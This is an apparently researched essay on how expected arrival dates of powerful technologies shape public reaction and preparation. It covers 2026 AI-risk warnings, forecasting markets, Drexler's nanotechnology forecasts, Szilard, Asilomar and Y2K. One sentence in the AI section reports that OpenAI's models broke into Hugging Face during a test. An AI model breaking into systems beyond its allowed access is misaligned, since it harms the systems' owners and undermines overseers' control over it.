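The closest thing to an alarm so far came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that other employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then spoke up too. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, they were behaving much as Yudkowsky had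 described.

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

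Gradual evidence can produce a sudden outcry if people wait for others to speak first. Suppose that ten researchers are all worried, but that the first will speak unprompted, the second only after one other person has, the third only after two have, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten do, but if the second is on vacation, only the first speaks, even though private opinion is the same. So Grace could be right about how beliefs change while Yudkowsky is right about when people admit to them.

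Other events may have contributed to the reaction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg analysis, says that people who feared catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but suggests that this summer may be remembered as the time their fears reached the wider public. It mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI's release of a new model, Astra, the week before Coxon resigned. We can't tell from this sequence how much of the reaction was to Coxon rather than to the models.

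The strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim now looks overstated, because senior people at leading companies have publicly treated very powerful AI as near without becoming outcasts. It is not yet clear whether he was right that this would happen too late to help much. It is also unclear whether ordinary people's timelines have changed. The L.A. Times described anxiety about AI as reaching new highs, but that is a newspaper's impression of one week, and people can worry about AI without expecting it to arrive sooner.

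Specialists disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. But 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought this while also believing that AGI already existed or would within five years. The poll is small and defines AGI more loosely than AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence, so its results do not show that researchers' forecasts have changed since 2024.

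### Why Zyvex impressed McCluskey

McCluskey took Zyvex seriously because smart people did, so he was partly responding to other people's opinions. But unlike a book, Zyvex also had a founder, Jim Von Ehr, who was spending his own money on it.

A bet of this kind is informative because it is less attractive to someone who does not believe in it. Anyone can say that assemblers are ten years away, but paying engineers for ten years is unappealing unless there is a real chance of success.

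However, the money gives only a lower limit on that chance. If success would return 30 times the investment, the bet is worth making at any probability above about 3%. Von Ehr's spending was therefore good evidence of his sincerity but poor evidence that assemblers would probably arrive within a decade. Founders are also the most optimistic people in their fields. If a thousand wealthy engineers consider a difficult idea and one funds it, outsiders learn mostly about that engineer, not about the idea's prospects.

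McCluskey was also confident because he had talked with Bruce Smith. He believed Smith's ideas could lead to an assembler in less than ten years if enough people worked on them, but he could not pass this confidence on to strangers, who had no reason to take his word for it.

*Thoughts on getting the attention of ordinary people for far-out ideas* suggested that a market in Zyvex stock would do much to solve the problem. A share price combines the opinions of everyone willing to buy or sell, and people who think it too high can profit by betting that it will fall. A reader who knows nothing about chemistry can see that other people have put money behind the price. McCluskey complained that US securities regulators put too many protections in the way of investors who wanted to "speak" by trading.

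The price would still have been an ambiguous guide to timelines, because Zyvex could do well by selling laboratory tools without ever building an assembler, or be ruined by a competitor that built one first. A contract that pays $1 if an assembler exists by a certain year is much clearer, but interest distorts its price over long periods. At 5% interest, a 50% chance of $1 in 20 years is worth about 19 cents today, so someone who reads the price as a probability will think the market's estimate is 19%. The organizers can prevent this by investing the stakes, so that the winner also collects the interest.

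### Play money

A play-money market avoids the legal obstacles, and one already existed, the Foresight Exchange, where people traded claims about future events. McCluskey doubted that adding Zyvex would help. He thought that if advocates set up a market mainly to publicize one claim, it would attract "True Believers" and make the message less credible.

The bias could be large. Suppose that 50 people in a community of 1,000 give assemblers an 80% chance of arriving by some date and the other 950 give them 5%. The average is just under 9%. If 40 of the believers and 10 of the skeptics trade, the average among traders is 65%. The absent skeptics would have a reason to trade if the market used real money instead of play money, because they could then expect to profit from the believers.

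He also had a little evidence from the exchange, which already listed a claim on when somebody would win the Feynman Grand Prize, Foresight's award for building a tiny robotic arm and a tiny computing device. The claim's price provided some of the information he wanted people to have, but it had apparently not convinced many of them.

### Do published odds persuade anyone?

Forecasting sites now publish free odds on AGI, far more than McCluskey had in 1999, but experts do not seem to have adopted them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts prediction markets, which center on the 2030s, with AI researchers' 2023 estimate of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 in 2026, although its members could have looked up the earlier dates for years. Differences in definition explain some of this gap. The panel's standard for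 AGI is stricter than most, so an expert could accept a market's odds on an easier question and still answer 2050.

Most forecasts on Metaculus earn only points and reputation, so McCluskey's worry about play money applies to it. People who volunteer to forecast AGI are also probably more excited about AI than most. Strangers do have a reason to trust Metaculus that they lacked with the Foresight Exchange's nanotechnology claims, because it has a public record of past forecasts. But that record covers only questions that have closed, and few of those were about events decades away.

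In 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus shifted to a later date, as did those of individual forecasters, which suggests that both were responding to the same news. Andrews and Farboodi found a link between Metaculus forecasts and bond yields, but those too may have been responding to the same news. To learn whether seeing the odds changes people's timelines, researchers would have to show the odds to randomly chosen people and ask them before and after when they expect the technology to arrive. Menon and Zhang's experiment came closest to this, and its participants hardly changed their timelines when they read experts' forecasts.

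Disagreement can affect how sure people are without changing their central date. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He bases the earlier dates largely on measured trends, such as those from METR. He leaves room for dates after 2045 partly because some smart people think AI will develop like an ordinary technology.

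Close contact with a respected forecaster does not guarantee agreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland share data, a computer model and an employer, yet the gap between their median dates has stayed about the same. Most skeptics in the 2023 collaboration would not have changed their views if leading safety researchers had changed theirs. McCluskey was influenced by people he already respected, but many people who see a price on a public website have no opinion of the traders behind it.

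## What happened with nanotechnology?

Drexler published his forecast forty years ago, so we can now compare what people expected of nanotechnology with what they did about it and what happened.

### "Ten to fifty years"

McCluskey wrote in 2022 that Drexler had predicted assemblers in 30 years, but that is the midpoint of the range Drexler gave. In the first chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that these developments "will sweep the world within ten to fifty years", which means between 1996 and 2036. Taken literally, the forecast has ten years left, although three-quarters of the range has passed without an assembler.

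Drexler gave the range in reply to readers who would rather wait and see whether anyone could build assemblers. He told them that the technology would arrive within their lifetimes or their families', and that waiting could lead to many millions of deaths and perhaps end life on Earth. McCluskey complained that advocates neglected timing, but Drexler, the leading advocate, addressed it in the field's best-known book. Reading Drexler's plainly stated range evidently did not change McCluskey's own default timeline.

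The New York Times reviewer also doubted that the revolution would come soon. He pointed out that evolution had needed about two billion years to get from the first cells to anything as complex as a nerve. This timeline is based on a single past case, and a poor one, because engineers can plan, while evolution works by trial and error.

Drexler disliked giving dates. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a 1992 hearing what to expect by 2010, he said that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how quickly a research program would overcome a series of obstacles. Then he gave a figure anyway. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book he wrote with two co-authors and which the Foresight Institute has put online, calls the timetable unpredictable. Other people were less reluctant:

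| Year | Forecaster | Forecast for molecular manufacturing | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Sweeps the world between 1996 and 2036 | 10–50 |
| 1992 | Drexler | Major applications by 2007 would not be surprising | 15 |
| 1994 | Drexler | Plan on 2014 for the benefits, 2004 for competitors | 20 and 10 |
| 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | No later than 2010 | 11 at most |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | Most likely 2025 | 20 |
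| 2013 | James Burke, historian of science | Everyone owns a "nano-fabricator" by 2042 | 29 |

In about 2018, James Lewis recalled several of these forecasts for the Foresight Institute and wondered whether the technology always appears to be about 20 years away. The table offers some support for this idea, since the later forecasts put the technology at least as far in the future as the earlier ones did.

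Someone with a single timeline can reasonably use different dates for different decisions. Drexler called both of the 1994 figures conservative, because which date is cautious depends on which mistake would do more harm. A company that counts on cheap molecular manufacturing to repay its debts is in trouble if the technology comes late, so it should plan on 20 years. A government that fears an enemy's molecular weapons is in trouble if they come early, so it should plan on 10.

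### What the believers did

The few people who took Drexler's dates seriously did prepare, mostly by writing, talking and holding meetings. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler and others founded the institute when his book came out in 1986, to secure the benefits of the coming technologies and avoid harm from carelessness, malice or unintended consequences. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed a Nanotechnology Study Group. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, recalled that its members were computer scientists, not chemists or physicists. They assumed that if one design for a molecular machine failed, another would work, and went straight to discussing what such machines would do to medicine, industry and war.

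Foresight's most concrete preparation was a set of safety guidelines for developers, drafted at a workshop in 1999 and published by the institute in 2000. Their main rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The rule was meant to prevent "gray goo", Drexler's term for a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the living world.

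Within a few years, the field's thinking had changed. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that could copy themselves, since a factory could do the work with parts that were useless outside it. They now worried more about people who would deliberately misuse the technology, and a design rule for responsible developers does little to stop them. This is an example of the nearsightedness Ord described, though the mistake did little harm, since the workshop and document cost little and the rule would still be a good one if anybody built a replicator.

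Phoenix and Mike Treder had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the consequences of molecular manufacturing. In 2006 the center announced on its website that the next industrial revolution was just around the corner and would transform the world of the early 21st century.

### Too fast or too slow?

Foresight and the center both expected an upheaval, but they disagreed about what to fear. When J. Storrs Hall became Foresight's president in 2009, Phoenix wrote that he would watch whether the institute began to address the dangers of molecular manufacturing as well as its promise, and that if it didn't, his center would have to provide the balance. Hall answered on Foresight's website that by far the greatest danger he saw was that nanotechnology would come too late, and perhaps from the wrong people as a result.

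He argued first that every year of delay in a technology that could cure disease kills people. An oxygen tent had arguably saved his life when he was two, and a heart-lung machine that had not been available a year earlier had saved his father's. He also imagined early humans setting up study panels to decide whether to use fire. They could have foreseen the burns, because they had seen forest fires, but not engines or moon rockets. Even a panel that identified every danger correctly would have made the mistake of voting against fire.

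Hall was right that people find it easier to picture the harms of a new technology than its benefits, and the comparison with fire is a good reason not to reject a technology because its benefits are vague. But it is a weak argument for hurrying one whose accidents might be final. The worst that early humans could do with fire was burn down their camp and the forest around it, and other bands could then learn from the mistake. Drexler had warned that assemblers might end life on Earth, which would leave no one to learn from the accident.

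The dispute between Hall and Phoenix shows a gap in McCluskey's account. They had similar beliefs about how much change was coming, and both felt urgency, but Hall wanted faster development and Phoenix wanted more work on the perils. Expecting a technology sooner may make people act without making them agree on what to do.

### "Never" and "not for centuries"

Many scientists who heard about assemblers doubted that they could work, so they never asked when they would arrive. Garfinkel interviewed chemists at MIT for *Whole Earth Review*, whose editor noted that public debate had until then lacked critiques of the science. Robert Silby objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, although they vibrate and bend. Rick Danheiser had spotted structures in Drexler's drawings that could not exist. Garfinkel himself argued that a molecular robot arm could easily pick up a lone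 atom, because lone atoms stick to nearly everything, but might not have enough energy to release it.

Drexler replied that assemblers would usually handle small reactive groups of atoms rather than single atoms. He also thought chemists and physicists were the best people to criticize his proposals, but that as scientists they tended to focus on what they could study now rather than what engineers could build in the future.

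The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that the world would "never" see Drexler's robots, for two reasons. First, an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and they would not fit in so small a space. Second, the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

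The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already position reactive molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and that many useful materials, such as steel and silicon, cannot be made that way. He said that if Drexler's machines worked without water, Drexler had to explain what kind of chemistry they would use, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Drexler answered that machines could guide the reactions mechanically, but neither man had an experiment that could settle the question. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

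Smalley expected nanotechnology to bring a revolution in the near future, but he thought assemblers would have no part in it. He had told Congress, quoting the official Mihail Roco with approval, that nanotechnology would affect people's lives at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and plastics combined. Persuading him that progress was faster than he supposed would therefore not have made him prepare for assemblers.

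In *My Critique of Drexler*, a post on Overcoming Bias written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, Robin Hanson agreed that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing and called Drexler one of his heroes. But he thought that showing what physics permits does little to predict how fast people will get there. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way since 1986, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, those percentages imply roughly 60 to 240 more years, a little less than his estimate. One reader agreed with the estimate as long as human minds did the work, but expected progress to speed up if machine intelligence took over much of it.

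Hanson's answer is close to the century that McCluskey attributed to newcomers, but he reached it by estimating a rate of progress. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, he had earlier worked out the economics of possibilities ranging from factories that can place some atoms precisely to household factories that copy themselves in much less than a year. He considered the radical scenarios less likely but worth an economist's time, because they would have larger effects and economists already understood the mild ones fairly well. People who think this way can study a technology without first concluding that it is near.

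### How the word changed

In the 2000s the word "nanotechnology" came to mean something other than Drexler's assemblers, which makes the public's reaction to assemblers even harder to interpret. The word already had other uses. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, as MIT Technology Review notes. By 1990, Garfinkel found, one professor was using it for making ever-smaller chips and another for synthetic chemistry. Drexler wanted people to keep what he called the original meaning, arguing that chip-making and chemistry already had names.

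Governments then began to fund nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most of its money went to materials, electronics and medicine. Researchers in these fields had good reason to call their work nanotechnology and to avoid being associated with self-copying robots. In 2003 Congress passed a law requesting a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to make things. Self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and stick, was already an ordinary part of chemistry, but Congress did not mention molecular manufacturing in the request. A few years later Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* had to specify "good old-fashioned nanotechnology" to make clear that it meant Drexler's kind.

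After this change, a person could hear a lot about nanotechnology without hearing about assemblers. Someone who asked when nanotechnology would arrive might learn that it was already in car tires, which contain tiny particles of carbon. That answer is accurate but gives no reason to think about molecular manufacturing. Such a person had no timeline for assemblers, so they shouldn't be counted as having a long one.

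### Preparing for small particles

People did prepare for the new kind of nanotechnology. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, since a substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. The city of Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to report the nanoparticles they handled and what they knew about the hazards. A 2009 European Union law required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials in their products from 2013.

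This fits McCluskey's claim, because officials acted on nanomaterials, which were already on sale, and did nothing about assemblers, which seemed remote. But the two differed in more than timing. Nobody doubted that nanomaterials existed. Their possible harm resembled that of asbestos and soot, which toxicologists knew how to study, and agencies already had the power to regulate chemicals. If someone had proved in 2004 that assemblers would arrive in five years, it is unclear which agency would have taken charge or what it would have done.

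Fear of assemblers may have helped bring about some of this work. Hanson thought that public interest in radical scenarios, and concern about them, had most likely led Congress to ask for research on nanotechnology's social effects. *Cognitive Barriers in Perception of Nanotechnology* (2006) also traces much of the early ethical debate to the controversy over molecular manufacturing, which split opinion between two extremes with little careful analysis in between. Scientists feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Alarm about a distant technology can thus draw money and attention to a nearer one with the same name.

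### Facts that pushed people apart

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues tested how learning about nanotechnology affects ordinary people's opinions of it. They recruited about 1,800 Americans for an online experiment in December 2006. Some participants read a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits before giving their opinions, and others did not.

In a survey described in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, more than 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. More than 90% still had an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, even when the researchers told them nothing about it. Their gut feeling about nanotechnology influenced their judgment of its risks and benefits more than any other factor.

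The same information made people's views diverge. Those with individualistic values, who tend to dismiss warnings about commerce and industry, focused on the benefits. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to worry more about environmental and technological dangers, focused on the risks. The views of liberals and conservatives diverged in a similar way.

Some researchers had expected support for nanotechnology to grow as people learned about it, because polls showed that the few people who knew much about it viewed it more favorably. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports no support for this "familiarity hypothesis". A likely explanation for the polls is that people who already like new technology are more inclined to read about it.

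Kahan and colleagues asked about risks and benefits, not dates, so their experiment did not test whether facts change timelines. It does support one part of McCluskey's account, that people form an impression of a technology almost at once and with hardly any information. But the researchers measured whether people thought nanotechnology was good or bad, and those people may have had no date in mind.

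The result is better evidence for McCluskey's rival explanation, that people's opinions about technology follow their allegiances. It also suggests a risk for a campaign about timing. If an advocate convinced both groups that assemblers were ten years away, the individualists might invest and the egalitarians might demand a ban. A survey might then show no change in average support for regulation, even though both groups had changed their beliefs about the date.

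### Revolutionary and familiar

McCluskey advised advocates to talk less about revolution and more about familiar trends. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology did both, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out in 2007. They promised a new industrial revolution when they wanted money or excitement, but when that promise made people nervous, they said nanotechnology was nothing new. Chemists had made polymers for decades, they explained, and Roman glassmakers had used silver and gold particles in the fourth century. Sparrow thought they should not switch between the two claims, because people are right to worry about a revolutionary technology and know what kinds of trouble to expect from a familiar one.

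This exposes a weakness in McCluskey's advice, because making a technology sound familiar can make it sound both more likely and less important. Suppose a listener thinks assemblers have a 10% chance of arriving in her lifetime, and would rate their effect on her life at 100. Multiplying the two gives 10, a rough measure of how much attention they deserve from her. A lecture about steady progress in chip-making then raises her estimate of the chance to 30%. If she still expects the same effect, the result rises to 30. But if the lecture also convinces her that assemblers are just the next step in chip-making, with an effect of 10, the result falls to 3, and she has less reason to prepare than before.

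Sparrow claimed only that fitting the two descriptions together takes care. McCluskey's version still works if the advocate says that a familiar process will lead to an unfamiliar result, as when steady doubling fills a pond with weeds. Drexler and his co-authors had tried something like this in 1991 in *Unbounding the Future*, which quotes an IBM researcher who expected transistors to shrink to the scale of atoms in about 2020. Chips did keep shrinking for decades, but this was a trend in chipmaking, and it did not lead to an assembler.

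Sparrow found a second contradiction, which bears more directly on timelines. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology was inevitable, but also that it was precarious and would fail to develop without more funding, friendlier laws and a better-informed public. To Drexler, the arrival of assemblers seemed "almost inevitable", barring worldwide destruction or controls. His kind of nanotechnology has turned out to be more precarious than inevitable.

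### Is it a waste to worry early?

Some philosophers thought even the little preparation that occurred was too much. In 2007 Alfred Nordmann criticized what he called speculative ethics, which he thought relied on a trick of grammar. The "if" clause of a sentence introduces a technology that might conceivably exist one day, and the "then" clause treats it as a fact that demands attention now. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and he did not want people to use it on incredible futures while real developments went unexamined.

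Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was the wrong thing to object to. She argued that any ethical guidance for research has to consider things that do not exist yet, and that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most valuable projects in ethics. She thought people should focus on the most important problems, whether current or possible.

Under Roache's rule, whether to study a scenario depends on how likely it is, how much it matters and how much one more person could contribute. By that standard, having a handful of people work on assemblers was easy to defend, though devoting half of all research on the ethics of nanotechnology to them would have been much harder to defend. Nordmann can point out that assemblers still don't exist, and that a committee which spent 2007 on gray goo would have done better to study inhaled nanotubes, but nobody had that information when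 deciding what to study.

Some of the effort also carried over to AI. Under Hall, Foresight broadened its work to include AI, and several people who had worried about assemblers in the 1990s, including Yudkowsky, later worried about AI instead. They kept their contacts and habits of thought despite the disappointment, which fits Ord's argument for investing in skills and organizations. But not all of those habits were necessarily good, and they may also have remained overconfident about dates.

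### Where molecular manufacturing stands

As of October 2026, nobody has built an assembler. The most direct attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They planned to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place with a fine tip. They planned to have large numbers of tips working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

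Nearly all of the group's published work was theoretical. One of its early simulations tested a tip that was supposed to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. A tip made with germanium pulled the atoms away in four attempts out of five, and one made with silicon did so every time. A later, more detailed simulation gave much better results for germanium, but no one in the group tried the germanium tip on real diamond.

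Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. He had joined after arguing with its supporters. Starting in 2008, his team spent ten months working with diamond and obtained a few blurry images of its surface, but they could not see the atoms well enough to know whether they had moved one. They then changed to silicon, where they used a microscope's tip to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used such tips to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

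Drexler had suggested a different starting point, protein design, and researchers have made more progress there. He expected engineers to design proteins first, use them as simple machines, and have those machines build tougher ones. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long protein chain would fold, and some had given up hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler quoted a biotechnologist who thought designing new enzymes might take less than ten or fifteen years. Researchers succeeded in 2008. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins with high accuracy. Chemists have also built molecular motors, and a British team made a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo and puts it down somewhere else.

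So people have reached the first stage of Drexler's path, somewhat late. No one has yet reached the next stage, in which protein machines build hard materials according to a plan. Hanson's guess of 10 to 30% of the way still seems fair, though it is hard to say what a percentage of an unknown path means.

### Why the forecast missed

McCluskey's explanation in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* is mainly political. He thought Drexler had assumed that at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. In his view, the United States could put its best people in charge of huge resources only from about 1940 to 1969, while it feared an enemy able to conquer it. Once that fear faded, ordinary politics returned to every large project. He had believed that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had had credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda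 was researching it, but reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the response to COVID-19 changed his mind.

Universities could have done the basic research, but he thought they showed no interest in Drexler's vision. He also saw little reason for investors to fund it, because he expected the pioneers to gain little lasting advantage. People would use the first assemblers partly to make better ones, and the companies that wrote early operating systems had gained little lasting advantage over Microsoft and Apple.

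The part about investors is more convincing than the part about governments. In the first chapter of his book, Drexler expected competition, rather than a crash program, to drive the technology forward, because each step toward assemblers would bring "immediate rewards" and put the next step within reach. The steps did bring rewards, but these drew companies toward other products. Companies that learned to engineer proteins made drugs and detergents, and those that learned to make smaller transistors made faster chips. By about 2007, governments and industry were spending some $10 billion a year on nanotechnology, but very little of it went to assemblers, because hardly anyone stood to gain from the particular steps that led to them.

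McCluskey also assumes that the technology would work if enough capable people tried to build it. He admits that comparing it with the Manhattan Project probably overstates how hard building it would be today, unless somebody wanted it within three years. Moriarty's ten months of work with diamond suggest that it may be harder than either McCluskey or Drexler supposed. But one small team's failure can't show what a large program would have achieved, and nobody ever funded one.

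### Was the long timeline right?

The outcome so far favors people who thought assemblers were a century away over those who believed Drexler. Suppose that in 1986 one person spread the arrival date evenly over Drexler's range of ten to fifty years, a second assumed a constant yearly chance with a median of 100 years, and a third said "never". The first gave a 25% chance of no assembler in the forty years since, the second 76%, and the third 100%. The outcome therefore favors the second forecast over the first by about three to one. It favors the third over the second by only 1.3 to one, so it is almost no evidence about whether Smalley was right.

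It is also unclear how many people held the long timeline. Most of Kahan's participants knew nothing about any kind of nanotechnology twenty years after the book, and many scientists had concluded that assemblers were impossible. The people who held the century-long timeline McCluskey describes were probably a fairly small group who had read or heard enough to take the idea seriously but not enough to pursue it.

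If those people reasoned as he thought they did, they were right for the wrong reason, because they judged the prediction by the size of the change and didn't consider how atoms stick to tools or who would pay for the research. Funders' disbelief may also have held the technology back by limiting the money for research.

Some skeptics had better grounds. Garfinkel warned in 1990 that a molecular arm would easily pick up an atom but then fail to release it, and the Nanofactory Collaboration's own early simulation ran into this problem fourteen years later. Drexler told Gore that he had no way to calculate how long the research would take, then gave an estimate of fifteen years. A listener who took the first statement more seriously than the estimate would have had good reason to doubt the date, but no reason to assume that the technology was a century away.

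## When have people prepared early, and what moved them?

Foresight's founders prepared for assemblers because they expected them within decades, which is how McCluskey thought people would behave. In other cases, a war, an imminent experiment, a government deadline or an accident has often mattered more than the expected date.

### Szilard's chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If some kind of atom released two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy released would be enormous. In 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, he applied for a British patent, and he had the government keep it secret.

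Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI to find out whether Szilard really foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her findings, several of his predictions were right, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His later efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, though this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

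Historians mostly agree, but their accounts make Szilard look less farsighted in the early years. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian doubts that Szilard had a concrete threat in mind in 1934, or thought that anyone else was working on his idea. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein writes that Szilard's patent doesn't describe a bomb and barely describes a reactor. Its main example was a reaction between carbon and beryllium that needed neutrons to travel in pairs, which nobody had observed. Nuclear fission, the reaction that does work, was unknown until the end of 1938. The physicists who dismissed Szilard in 1934 therefore had good reasons.

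His design had been wrong, but his years of thinking about chain reactions still helped him. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he knew at once that he needed to measure whether each fission released more than one neutron.

He then tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from interviews and the physicists' papers. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Szilard also recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked, put it at 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may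 die of it. A better forecast would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about what a 10% chance requires people to do.

Szilard's friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. By early April 1939 they had the support of Columbia's main American competitor, a laboratory in Washington, as well as two leading British physicists and Niels Bohr. Bohr very much doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, but he went along. Fermi, who also didn't believe that a bomb was near, disliked the plan but agreed to abide by the majority.

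Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and Weart considers them entirely correct about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. Joliot also believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to attract money for research on nuclear power. In addition, a news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same result. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it.

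French scientists published their findings in April 1939. Within weeks, scientists in Germany and Britain had written to their governments about uranium, and official research began in both countries.

An effort to keep fission research secret succeeded a year later, in June 1940. As Germany was defeating France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and they agreed. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that American physicists were now practically on a war footing. He attributed his change of mind to the war, not to a new estimate of when a bomb would be ready.

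One result that physicists withheld that spring may have been important. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists concluded the opposite from their own experiments and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found hardly any evidence that the organizers meant to prevent dangers fifteen or more years away, although people sometimes cite the conference as a model of early preparation.

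The historian Doogab Yi (2025) traces the worry to an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, where Janet Mertz, a graduate student, started work in December 1970 on a virus that causes tumors. Berg's group planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist objected, and Berg gave up the plan. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described methods that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could soon do the kind of experiment Berg had abandoned.

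In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments. The halt was voluntary, but everyone complied. The Asilomar conference then replaced the halt with rules that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment and deferred the most dangerous experiments.

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. They deliberately left out the longer-term concerns, which were biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that they considered only experiments scientists wanted to do and ignored what companies might do with the technology.

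The scientists had motives besides safety. They wanted to get back to work, and many feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. The National Institutes of Health then made following the rules a condition of its funding. Companies followed them too, though they did not depend on that money.

The dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent, though scientists still disagree about whether their colleagues should have known this in 1975. The people who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was likely, and a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a halt of several months. Researchers who had moved into the field without training in handling microbes also learned basic safety from the rules.

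It is less clear that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed for these experiments turned out to be hardier than expected. Grace also points out that halving the chance of an escape does not always halve the harm. Suppose one dangerous organism escapes every month, and better procedures reduce this to one every two months. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half of them, but if it destroys civilization, they delay that by only a month.

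### A date that everybody knew

Nobody could dispute when the year 2000 problem would arrive. Programmers had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about it in print in 1971, but the article that alerted many managers, "Doomsday 2000" by the consultant Peter de Jager, did not appear until 1993.

Most of the repairs came even later. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort. Federal agencies had fixed about half of their most important systems by that summer, and 92% by March 31, 1999, the White House budget office's target date for finishing. The agencies' estimated costs rose from $2.3 billion in early 1997 to more than $8 billion.

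Some of this delay was sensible. When a technology might arrive in any year, people have reason to start before the expected date in case it comes early. That reason does not apply when the date is certain. If a repair takes three years and the deadline is 30 years away, an organization can wait 27 years at no risk and keep its money in the meantime. Managers in the 1970s could also hope to replace the software long before 2000.

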